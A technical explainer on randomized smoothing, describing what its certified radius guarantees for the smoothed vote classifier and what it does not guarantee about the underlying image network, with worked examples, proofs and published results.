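# What a Randomized Smoothing Certificate Covers: The Smoothed Classifier and the Base Network

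## How smoothing turns one classifier into another

Randomized smoothing is a machine learning technique for building classifiers whose answers provably stay the same when the input changes slightly. It starts from an existing classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories. To classify an image, a program makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise to each copy, runs the network on each one and returns the most common category. A theorem gives a distance around the original image within which the most common answer cannot change. The standard version of the theorem comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019).

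The trained network classifies an image in a single pass, while the smoothed classifier takes a vote over the network's answers on noisy copies of the image. The two often agree, but they are different functions of the input, and the theorem is about the smoothed classifier.

### Adversarial examples and certificates

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gives a different answer. In images the change is often too small for a person to notice. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks, gives an example using a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. A standard network scored the winning class 10.2 above the runner-up, but that lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07. Distances here are Euclidean (L2), meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in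 pixel values, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A distance of 1.0 is enough to switch one pixel value from fully off to fully on, or to shift 1,000 of them by 8 steps out of 255. Researchers have proposed many defences, but most stopped the attacks known at the time and then failed against stronger ones, so resisting known attacks doesn't prove that a classifier will resist others.

A certificate replaces the evidence of a failed attack with a proof that a named classifier's answer cannot change anywhere within a stated distance of a particular input. That distance is the certified radius, R. The proof covers only stability. As Brau and colleagues point out, a classifier that is confidently wrong at an input stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test images that the classifier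 gets right with a certified radius of at least r.

Neural networks are hard to certify directly. Deciding exactly whether a network built from the common ReLU units is stable around an input is NP-complete, so the running time of known exact methods can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. Faster methods give conservative bounds, and in 2019 none of these worked on networks large enough for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. That has since changed. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes networks with up to a billion parameters that have a built-in limit on their sensitivity, and its certificates apply to those networks directly. Cohen and colleagues instead built a second classifier from the original network. The original remains just as hard to analyse, but proving stability for the second classifier is easy.

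### The base network and the smoothed classifier

The base network, f, is the trained model that smoothing queries. It takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and returns one class. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so there d is 150,528. Let ε be random noise in which each of the d coordinates is an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed classifier, g, is

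g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c).

g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy of x. If that class is A, its probability is the vote share, p_A, and the probability of the runner-up class is p_B. The noise level is the same for every input.

The base network divides the input space into regions, one for each class, and the borders between them can be arbitrarily jagged. The smoothed classifier centres a Gaussian cloud on x and returns the class whose region holds the largest part of the cloud. If x moves a little, the cloud moves with it, and because the cloud has no sharp edge, the part of it in any one region changes only gradually. A tiny step across a border can change the base network's prediction, but the smoothed classifier's prediction changes only when x has moved far enough for another region to hold the largest part of the cloud.

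The definition allows f to be any function from inputs to classes, deterministic or random, with any architecture and training history. Smoothing only needs to query f. This generality remains the technique's main attraction, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) relies on it to treat the certificate as a function of the class probabilities alone.

The accuracy of g depends heavily on how f was trained. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 224 × 224 photograph has a typical Euclidean length of about 194, which is σ times the square root of d. A network trained only on clean photographs may misclassify most of the noisy copies, in which case g is wrong too. Cohen and colleagues therefore used noise training, in which f is trained on images with Gaussian noise added at the same σ that g uses.

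### The theorem

Write Φ(z) for the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns A at every point x + δ for which the length of the perturbation δ is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

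With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, and since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This shorter form also gives a valid radius when there are many classes, because the runner-up can never have more than 1 − p_A. The theorem still holds, with a smaller radius, if a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B. Practical use depends on these bounds because nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a large network.

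If σ = 0.5 and f returns A on 99% of noisy copies, then R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. At the same σ, a vote share of 99.9% gives a radius of about 1.55, a share of 90% gives 0.64, and a share of 60% gives only 0.13. A higher σ increases R at a fixed vote share, but the added noise also makes the images harder for f to classify, which lowers the vote share.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Let δ be a fixed perturbation. The proof assumes only that f returns A on a share p_A of the cloud centred on x. To show that g still returns A at x + δ, it must show that f returns A on more than half of the cloud centred on x + δ. Since f could be any classifier with that vote share, the proof considers the one whose share of A falls the most when the cloud moves.

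The worst possible f returns A on a set of points that holds a share p_A of the original cloud and as little as possible of the moved cloud. To build this set, we add points in increasing order of the ratio of the moved cloud's density to the original's, and stop when the share reaches p_A. For two Gaussians with the same σ, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily in that direction. The set is therefore a half-space on the side away from the shift, with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The worst f returns A on that side and B on the other. This argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to test one statistical hypothesis against another.

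What remains is arithmetic. For the worst f, the boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. If the cloud moves towards it by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, the share of A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other f with the same vote share keeps at least as much, so the radius holds for all of them. In the example above, the worst-case share of A is still about 63% after a shift of 1.0 and reaches 50% at 1.16. After a shift of 1.3 it is down to 39%, and g has changed its answer. With more than two classes the proof uses a pair of half-spaces, one giving the lowest possible share for A and the other the highest possible share for the runner-up, and R is the distance at which the two shares meet.

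The same construction shows that the formula is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, there is some f with the same vote shares for which the perturbation changes g's output, so certifying a larger ball requires knowing more about f. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) and *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) had already proved guarantees for smoothing with Gaussian noise, but with smaller radii. Tightness here concerns the worst f. Real networks are not half-spaces, and a particular g may be stable well beyond R.

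### The same result as a limit on speed

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by a distance t never changes its output by more than L × t. The smoothed score of a class c at x is the probability that f returns c on a noisy copy of x. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) and *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) both proved that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed score is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, whatever f is.

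When the input moves by ‖δ‖, the transformed score of A can fall by at most ‖δ‖/σ, and that of the runner-up can rise by at most the same amount. The gap between them, Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), therefore cannot close until 2‖δ‖/σ equals that gap. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius R.

Transforming the scores by Φ⁻¹ gives a larger certified radius. Salman and colleagues also show that the raw scores are Lipschitz, with a constant of about 0.8/σ, but the radius derived from this can never exceed about 0.63σ, even when the vote is unanimous. In the worked example it would be 0.31 instead of 1.16. The radius is smaller because a single Lipschitz constant doesn't account for the raw score levelling off as it approaches 0 or 1.

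Brau and colleagues note that the constant depends only on the noise level. The base network contributes only the vote shares, and its own output may still jump as abruptly as it did before smoothing.

### PREDICT and CERTIFY

If f is a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly, because that would require adding up f's answers over every possible noise pattern. The smoothed classifier g is therefore a mathematical ideal. In practice, a computer runs a sampled classifier, a program that draws n noisy copies of the input, counts f's answers, and returns the most common one or abstains. Cohen and colleagues give one program for predicting and one for certifying.

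PREDICT takes the network, the noise level, the input, a number of samples n and a tolerated error rate α, and proceeds as follows.

1. It draws n noisy copies of x, runs f on each and counts the answers.
2. It picks out the two most common classes and their counts.
3. It tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced a split as uneven as the one between these two counts.
4. If the p-value of the test is at most α, it returns the most common class. Otherwise it abstains.

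PREDICT returns a class or abstains, and it does not give a radius. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α. With n = 100 and α = 0.001, it returns a class if the samples split 70 to 30 and abstains if they split 60 to 40.

CERTIFY has the harder job of finding the winning class and also bounding its vote share.

1. It draws a small batch of noisy copies (100 in the experiments) and takes the most common answer as its guess for A.
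2. It draws a large fresh batch (100,000) and counts how often f returns A.
3. From this count it computes a lower confidence bound on p_A, one that lies at or below the true value with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above one half, it returns the class A together with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains.

Step 2 uses a fresh batch because a count taken from the same batch that selected the winner would tend to overestimate its probability. For the runner-up, CERTIFY uses one minus the bound. Sampling can reduce the certified radius only slightly. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies give A at σ = 0.5, the radius is only about 0.02 below the ideal 1.16. With probability at least 1 − α, a radius that CERTIFY returns is correct for g. How far sampling can make the program that answers users differ from g is a separate question.

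### The 2019 results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, with noise and used it as f. They ran CERTIFY with α = 0.001 on 500 test images at each of three noise levels. The radius 0 column gives the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
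| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The headline result is in the top row: 67% standard accuracy, and 49% of images both correctly classified and certified at radius 0.5. The compromise over σ is plain to see, as each increase in noise buys longer radii and costs accuracy on clean images. The zeros come from the sampling. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the confidence bound stays slightly below 1, and the longest radius CERTIFY can return is about 3.8σ. (The summary table in the paper credits the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.50. The detailed results in its appendix give it to σ = 1.00, and the limit of 3.8σ rules out the smaller value.)

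These numbers have since been surpassed. Later in 2019, Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% by training f on adversarial examples aimed at the smoothed classifier, with the same certification program and ResNet-50 architecture. More recent work mostly avoids noise training and instead places a denoiser, often a diffusion model of the kind that generates images, in front of a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues write the smoothed classifier as a vote over the combined output of denoiser and classifier, so the pair serves as f and the theorem still applies. They also find that the denoiser's errors can produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on, and they retrain the classifier to handle them. In *Adaptive Diffusion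 Denoised Smoothing* (2025), the classifier behind the denoiser is a large BEiT model with 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, far above anything in the table.

The base models have improved a great deal, but the theorem still applies to the smoothed classifier g. Cohen and colleagues remark in their conclusion that "the smoothed classifier is not itself a neural network", although it uses one. The 49% in the table is therefore a result for g, built from a ResNet-50 at σ = 0.25, and not for the ResNet-50 itself.

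## What a certificate for the vote says about the network

The 49% that Cohen and colleagues reported with a ResNet-50 implies something about the network f itself, because the smoothed classifier g has no information except f's answers. A certificate limits how often f can give an answer other than class A on noisy copies of an input, but it does not determine f's answer at any one point. As a result, f can be fragile at a point where g has a large certified radius, and g can be wrong at a point where f is robust.

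### A floor on the vote share

The worst-case share of A in the theorem's proof is also a floor for the real f. If f returns A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, then at any point at distance r from x it returns A on at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

of the noisy copies of that point. The theorem uses this floor only to check that A still wins. Taken alone, it is a guarantee about f, and it holds in every direction at once, including the direction an attacker would choose. For p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, where the certified radius is 1.16, the floor falls as follows.

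| Distance r from x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.16 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f returns A on at least this share of noisy copies | 99% | 97% | 91% | 80% | 63% | 50% | 25% |

The lower bound on A's share of the vote still applies beyond the certified radius. At radius 1.5 it is 25%, which is too low to guarantee that A wins but shows that f still returns A for some of the noisy inputs.

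With more than two classes, the floor on A's share of the noisy copies can drop below one half inside the certified radius. For example, if σ = 0.5 and f returns A on 60% of the copies and the runner-up on 10%, the certified radius is 0.38. At distance 0.3, the floor for A is only 36%, while the ceiling for the runner-up, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ), is 25%. So g still returns A there, although f may return other classes on nearly two thirds of the noisy copies.

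The guarantee concerns an average because smoothing can bound only averages. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives the general form. For any function h with values between 0 and 1, a smoothing certificate gives lower and upper bounds on the average of h over the noise at every input in the certified neighbourhood. The vote share is the case where h is 1 if f returns A and 0 otherwise. This form does not refer to the value of h at any particular input.

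### Single points and the certified ball

The certificate does not determine f(x), the base network's output at x. Two networks can agree everywhere except at x, where one returns A and the other returns B. Gaussian noise has a continuous distribution, so a noisy copy of any input has probability zero of landing exactly on x. The two networks therefore have the same vote shares at every input, and so the same smoothed classifier and the same certified radius. The same argument applies to any perturbed input x + δ.

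No real network changes its answer at one isolated point, but the gap between the smoothed classifier and the base network doesn't depend on that. The noisy copies that decide the vote are far from x. For a 224 × 224 photograph at σ = 0.5, they lie about 194 away, so in practice none falls inside a certified ball of radius 1.16.

The base network f can even disagree with g at every point a correct certificate covers. Suppose the inputs have 3,072 dimensions, as CIFAR-10 images do, and σ is 0.25. Suppose also that f answers B at x and at every point within distance 1 of x, and A everywhere else. The chance that a noisy copy of x falls within that distance is below 1 in 10^2,800, so g answers A. In CERTIFY, f would answer A on all 100,000 copies, and the procedure would return A with a radius of 0.95, the largest it can return at this noise level. But f answers B at every point within that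 radius.

### A thin slab close to the input

In that example f and g disagree at x, so a user could catch the problem by running f once on the clean input. Now suppose f returns A everywhere except in a flat slab, in any orientation, that begins 0.1 from x and is 0.01 thick. Then f(x) and g(x) are both A, so that check would not reveal the problem.

Let σ be 0.5. Only the noise along the chosen direction matters, and along any single direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation 0.5. The slab covers the stretch from 0.1 to 0.11, or from 0.20 to 0.22 standard deviations, so it holds

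Φ(0.22) − Φ(0.20) ≈ 0.0078

of the noise, about 0.8%. That gives p_A ≈ 0.992 and a certified radius of 0.5 × 2.42 ≈ 1.21. Yet f changes its answer at distance 0.1, which is one twelfth of the certified radius.

Thinning the slab to 0.0001 without moving it raises the certified radius to about 1.89, but f still changes its answer at 0.1. Moving the 0.01-thick slab closer, so that it begins 0.001 from x, leaves the radius at about 1.2. So the certified radius, however large, puts no lower limit on the distance at which f changes its answer.

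The certificate also understates g's robustness. Wherever the input moves, the slab holds at most 0.8% of the noise, so g returns A everywhere and its true robust radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this in their appendix. Their f takes a single number and returns −1 on an interval around zero and 1 elsewhere, with the interval just narrow enough that 1 wins the vote at zero. The smoothed classifier returns 1 for every input, including zero, where f returns −1. Yet the radius the theorem certifies at zero can be made arbitrarily small.

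### A robust network that loses the vote

The base network f can also be robust at x while the smoothed classifier g is certified for a different class. With 3,072 dimensions and σ = 0.25 as before, let f return A inside a ball of radius 1 around x and B outside it. No perturbation shorter than 1 changes f's answer at x. But the noise has a typical length of 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 13.9, so almost every noisy copy lands far outside the ball, and g returns B with a large certified radius. For A to win the vote at this noise level, the ball would need a radius of about 13.9.

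Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) prove in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that smoothing removes a ball-shaped class region of radius ρ once σ exceeds ρ√c/√d, where c is the number of classes and d the number of dimensions. For a ball of radius 1 with two classes in 3,072 dimensions, this bound is about 0.026. A direct calculation puts the true threshold lower, at about 0.018. The smallest σ in the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10 was 0.12, which is above both values.

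Their result also has a version that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, d. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every possible image fits inside a ball of radius √d/2. With two classes, the limit on σ for that ball is about 0.71. So if f assigns a class only to points inside the ball, meaning only to real images and their surroundings, no input can receive a certificate for that class when σ is above about 0.71. Smoothing at σ = 1.0, which is common, still works because noise training pushes the class regions far out into the space of noisy images.

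High accuracy on clean data doesn't protect f from this either. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, give an example that fits on a sheet of paper. The data come from two discs of radius 1, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and each disc is one class. Let f return −1 on the left disc and +1 on the whole of the rest of the plane. It makes no mistakes on the data. But once σ reaches about 1.48 the left disc can never hold half of the noise, so g returns +1 everywhere and gets half of the data wrong. (In fact σ = 0.85 is already enough.)

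The cause, in their account, is that the noise doesn't depend on where the data are. Most of the votes in the example come from empty parts of the plane, where f's predictions don't affect its accuracy. Głuch and Urbanke show that the vote can also fail when the noise is weighted by the density of the data, which removes the votes from empty regions. They construct a task in which f's error rate shrinks exponentially with the dimension while the error rate of the data-weighted vote stays constant, because a single misclassified point can make the vote wrong at exponentially many others. They then replace the noise with a division of the space into small random cells, and g takes a vote among the data points in each cell. If the cells are smaller than the gap between the classes, each point that f misclassifies can make g misclassify at most two.

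### Linear networks, where the two classifiers coincide

For one kind of network the certificate describes f exactly. Suppose f has two classes and a flat boundary, so that it returns the sign of w·x + b for some list of weights w and a constant b. The distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, and no shorter perturbation can change f's answer. Noise moves the input towards or away from the boundary by an amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Since that curve is symmetric, more than half of the noisy copies stay on x's side, and g(x) = f(x) at every input off the boundary. The share that stays is

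p_A = Φ(distance/σ),

and putting this into the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives back the distance itself.

Suppose f is linear and its decision boundary is 0.6 away from the input. The vote share is 99.2% at σ = 0.25 and 72.6% at σ = 1.0, but the certified radius R is 0.6 in both cases. Cohen and colleagues prove in their appendix that R equals the distance to the boundary for a linear f, and that some perturbation just longer than R changes the answer. Smoothing such a classifier takes much more computation than the division that gives the same distance.

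A linear classifier f is guaranteed to agree with its smoothed version g only when there are two classes. With three, f can give one class a narrow wedge, such as one 20 degrees wide, between two broad neighbours. For an input just inside the tip of the wedge, the noise spreads almost evenly in all directions, so the wedge's class gets only about 6% of the votes. f returns that class, but g returns one of its neighbours.

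### Curved boundaries

Slabs and balls are artificial shapes, and one might hope that the certificate transfers to f when the boundary is smooth and nearly flat, as it may be in a trained network. In high dimension even a very slight bend breaks the link. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, take an approximation from reliability engineering for the share of noisy copies that cross the boundary. If x lies β standard deviations from a flat boundary, the share is Φ(−β). For a curved boundary they multiply this by one factor for each of the d − 1 directions along the surface,

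1/√(1 + βκ),

where κ is the curvature in that direction. Each factor may be very close to 1, but for a CIFAR-10 image there are 3,071 of them.

The certified radius R depends on how f's boundary curves, even when the boundary's distance from x is fixed. In each case below, σ is 0.25 and the boundary lies exactly 0.5 from x. If the boundary is flat, 2.3% of the noisy copies cross it and R is 0.5, equal to the distance. Suppose instead that the boundary is a sphere around class A with a radius of 500, about nine times the diagonal of the cube that holds every CIFAR-10 image. A noisy copy moves about 13.9 sideways, and over that length the sphere curves inwards by 13.9²/(2 × 500) ≈ 0.19. A copy therefore leaves class A if the noise carries it only 0.31 towards the boundary, so 11% of copies leave and R drops to 0.31. If the sphere surrounds the other class instead, a copy must move 0.69 towards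 the boundary to cross it, so only 0.3% do and R rises to 0.69.

The last case matters most for anyone who wants to read R as a property of the network. The certificate there overstates f's own distance by nearly 40%, even though the example has no slab or isolated point and its boundary would look almost straight in a plot of a two-dimensional slice. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) connects f's distance to its behaviour in noise, but only by assuming that near each image the boundary fits between two parallel planes. It supports this assumption with cross-sections of deep networks' boundaries, which have very low curvature. The sphere of radius 500 shows how close together those planes would have to be.

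In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) consider the same limitation from g's side, pointing out that the vote share carries no information about the curvature of the boundary. They compare the standard certificate with a "perfect" certificate, which uses full knowledge of f to find the lowest vote share that any perturbation of a given length can cause. For cone-shaped boundaries and noise spread evenly over a ball, the gap between the two grows as the cone sharpens, and in the sharpest case it approaches the largest possible value as the dimension increases. On CIFAR-10, with three networks trained on this kind of noise, they found that nearly half of the correctly classified images failed a test that an image must pass if the standard certificate is the best possible for it.

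Their remedy is to query f with several noise distributions while certifying. This can bring the certificate as close to the perfect one as desired, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the dimension. Even the perfect certificate concerns g, since it bounds a vote share under noise. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead derives a new radius for the vote from a Lipschitz constant for the base classifier. A Lipschitz constant for the network's scores would also certify f directly, but that guarantee would come from the constant alone.

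### At least half of the noisy copies lie near a change of class

So far the certificate has put no upper or lower limit on f's robustness. For noisy inputs, however, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives an upper limit. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) credits the inequality to Sudakov and Tsirelson (1974) and Borell (1975).

By the classical isoperimetric theorem, a disc has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with a given area. The Gaussian version replaces area with the share of a Gaussian cloud that a set contains. Among sets with the same share, a half-space gains the least when expanded by a fixed distance in every direction. In the form given by *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), if a set holds a share Φ(a) of a cloud with standard deviation 1, then the points within distance η of the set make up at least Φ(a + η) of the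 cloud.

Applied to a base network, the argument takes three steps.

1. Let E be the set of all points where f returns something other than A. It holds 1 − p_A of the noise around x, which equals Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p_A)).
2. Expand E by a distance t. With noise level σ, the expanded set holds at least Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p_A) + t/σ) of the noise.
3. Choose t = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The two terms cancel, and the share is at least Φ(0), which is one half.

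So at least half of the noisy copies of x lie within σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the two-class certified radius, of a point that f does not classify as A. With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, g's answer is constant within 1.16 of x, and at least half of the noisy copies are within 1.16 of a point that f does not classify as A. The certified radius is therefore a lower bound on g's robustness at x and an upper bound on the median distance from a noisy copy to such a point.

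The two bounds also agree away from the halfway mark. A noisy copy is safe to distance r if f returns A everywhere within r of it. Step 2 shows that the share of noisy copies of x that are safe to distance r is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which is also the floor on the vote share at distance r from x. In the example, f must return A on at least 63% of the noisy copies of any point 1.0 away from x, and at most 63% of the noisy copies of x can be safe to distance 1.0. The other 37% or more have a point within 1.0 where f gives a different answer. Both bounds are exact when the region where f returns A is a half-space, which is the worst case for the vote and the best case for the distance from noisy copies to a change of class.

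For other shapes, f does worse than the limit on its noisy inputs. In the example with the slab 0.1 from x, the limit is 1.21, but half of the noisy copies lie within about 0.34 of the slab.

When the votes are sampled, this upper limit on f's distance needs an upper confidence bound on p_A. CERTIFY uses a lower confidence bound, which is the safe choice for a claim about g. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000 at σ = 0.5, the radii computed from the two bounds differ by only about 0.04. If all 100,000 copies return A, the sample is consistent with p_A = 1 and gives no finite upper limit.

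### Error rates in noise and the distance to the nearest error

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used the same inequality to argue that adversarial examples need no special explanation. Image classifiers make errors on images with random noise, and they argue that in high dimension even a small rate of such errors means that there is an error close to the original image.

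They start with a linear classifier. If it misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the nearest error is at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, that distance is about 0.23. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the image, closer than the nearest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a typical copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. More generally, *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) had found that for sufficiently flat boundaries, the distance to the boundary in a random direction is about √d times the distance in the worst direction. A network can therefore withstand random noise many times larger than the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

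Ford and colleagues then tested whether real networks behave like linear ones. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They also searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that changes the image in small steps to increase the network's loss. They did this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for networks trained normally and networks trained with noise. On CIFAR-10, they also tested a network trained on adversarial examples. Most images fell close to the linear prediction. The network trained on adversarial examples departed from it the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

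Noise training did more to raise the noise level a network could tolerate, and adversarial training did more to raise the distance to the nearest error. Smoothing depends on noise tolerance, so a base network trained for smoothing can gain considerable vote share with a smaller gain in its own robustness.

This comparison for clean images is empirical, since the inequality applies only to noisy copies. An attack may also miss the closest error, so the measured distances may be too long. An ImageNet picture of a panda in the same paper illustrates the risk. At σ = 0.08, the network classified 0.1% of the panda's noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The linear prediction put the nearest such error at 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack free to aim at any class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

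The bound is a theorem for noisy images, and Ford and colleagues tested how close networks come to it. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked every copy and took the median distance to an error. For all five networks, this distance was close to the largest their error rates in noise allowed. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did better on this measure mainly because it made fewer errors in noise.

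The limit still matters after noise training. For a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test images had an error rate under noise of at least one in a thousand. For each of those images, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.31 of an error. Raising the limit to 5.0 at σ = 0.6 would require an error rate below one in 10^15.

One reported exception among clean images is a published network for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Adversarial training had made it robust to small changes in every pixel, apparently by teaching it to round each pixel to black or white. Under Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for a network with ordinary training. If both networks were smoothed at that noise level, the adversarially trained one would have a lower average vote share for the correct digit, even though it is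 harder to attack.

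## Where the two classifiers give different answers

The base network f and the smoothed classifier g disagree at a clean input x when f(x) ≠ g(x). A low vote share under noise, like that of the adversarially trained MNIST network, shortens g's certified radius but doesn't determine whether f and g return the same class.

### Disagreement and inconsistency

Inconsistency is the share of noisy copies on which f returns a class other than the winner, or 1 − p_A, so it depends only on f's outputs on the copies. Suppose f returns "cat" on a clean photograph and on 55% of its noisy copies. The inconsistency is 45%, but f and g agree on the photograph. If f instead returns "dog" on the clean photograph and "cat" on 99.9% of the copies, the inconsistency is 0.1%, but f and g disagree, much as they did when f returned a different class inside a small ball around x.

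g agrees with f on an image whenever f gives its clean answer on more than half of the noisy copies. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that if altering an image changes f's answer, then f's lead on the clean image (the gap between its highest and second-highest class scores) is at most √2 times the length of the change in its scores. This holds for any classifier and any alteration, including Gaussian noise. f and g therefore agree if f's lead exceeds this limit for more than half of the noisy copies, so they can disagree only where f's lead is small compared with the change that noise causes in its scores.

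Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, train f to reduce inconsistency. Let F(x) be the list of class probabilities that f computes for an input, and let F̂(x) be the average of F(x + ε) over the noise. For each training image x with correct label y, their method minimises the average over the noise of

L(F(x + ε), y) + λ L(F(x + ε), F̂(x)),

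where L is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another. The first term is ordinary noise training. The second pulls the prediction for each noisy copy towards the average prediction, with a strength set by λ. Two noisy copies per image are enough in practice.

Neither term contains F(x), the prediction for the clean image. Li and colleagues had earlier proposed stability training, whose loss does contain it:

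L(F(x), y) + λ L(F(x), F(x + ε)).

This loss is lower when f classifies the clean image correctly and gives the same answer on noisy copies. Jeong and Shin compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network at σ = 0.5. The average certified radius in the table includes misclassified images, each with a radius of zero.

| Training method | g's accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | Certified accuracy at 1.0 | Average certified radius |
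|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 0.525 |
| Noise training with consistency term (λ = 20) | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 0.737 |
| Stability training | 60.6% | 41.4% | 23.9% | 0.521 |

The consistency term lowers accuracy by 6.7 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by nearly 16 points. Stability training does no better than plain noise training on the average radius. Jeong and Shin attribute this to the fact that it requires f to perform well on both clean and noisy images, which is harder. Consistency training, which gives better certificates, doesn't constrain f's answer on clean images. The table reports results only for g, so it doesn't show how f performs on clean images.

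Low inconsistency also doesn't mean a classifier is good. On MNIST, with λ set to 40, training often produced a network whose smoothed version had the largest certifiable radius on every input, but its accuracy was no better than guessing.

### How averaging moves a boundary

With two classes, g's boundary is the set of points where f assigns half of the noisy copies to each class. Maho and colleagues locate it with the curvature approximation described earlier. For a point x in class A, β standard deviations from f's boundary, the share of noisy copies that cross f's boundary is approximately Φ(−β) multiplied by a factor 1/√(1 + βκ) for each direction along the boundary, where κ is the curvature in that direction. The sign of κ determines which way smoothing moves the boundary.

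- If the boundary is flat, every curvature is zero and the share is one half only at β = 0. The boundaries of f and g coincide.
- If the boundary curves around x, so that the region of class A is convex, the curvatures are negative and each factor is above 1. The share can then reach one half while x is still inside f's region, so g's boundary lies closer to x than f's does.
- If the boundary curves away from x, the factors are below 1 and g's boundary lies farther out than f's.

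f and g disagree in the strip between their boundaries. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, where a sphere of radius 500 surrounds class A, the strip is about σ²d/(2 × 500) wide. The sphere curves inwards by about that much over the length of the noise, and a point must be at least that far inside f's boundary for A to win the vote.

| Noise level σ | Width of the strip where f returns A and g returns B |
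|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 3.08 |

The strip's width grows with the square of the noise level σ, while the certified radius at a fixed vote share grows in proportion to σ, so doubling σ doubles the radius but makes the strip four times as wide.

The approximation gets the direction of the shift right but is unreliable about its size. Engineers use it for rare failures, where β is large. At β = 0 it puts half of the noisy copies outside the boundary, whatever the curvature, but at σ = 0.25 about 78% of the noisy copies of a point on this sphere fall outside it. At σ = 0.5 the formula gives a strip about 0.99 wide, compared with 0.77 from the direct calculation, and at σ = 0.25 it gives no strip.

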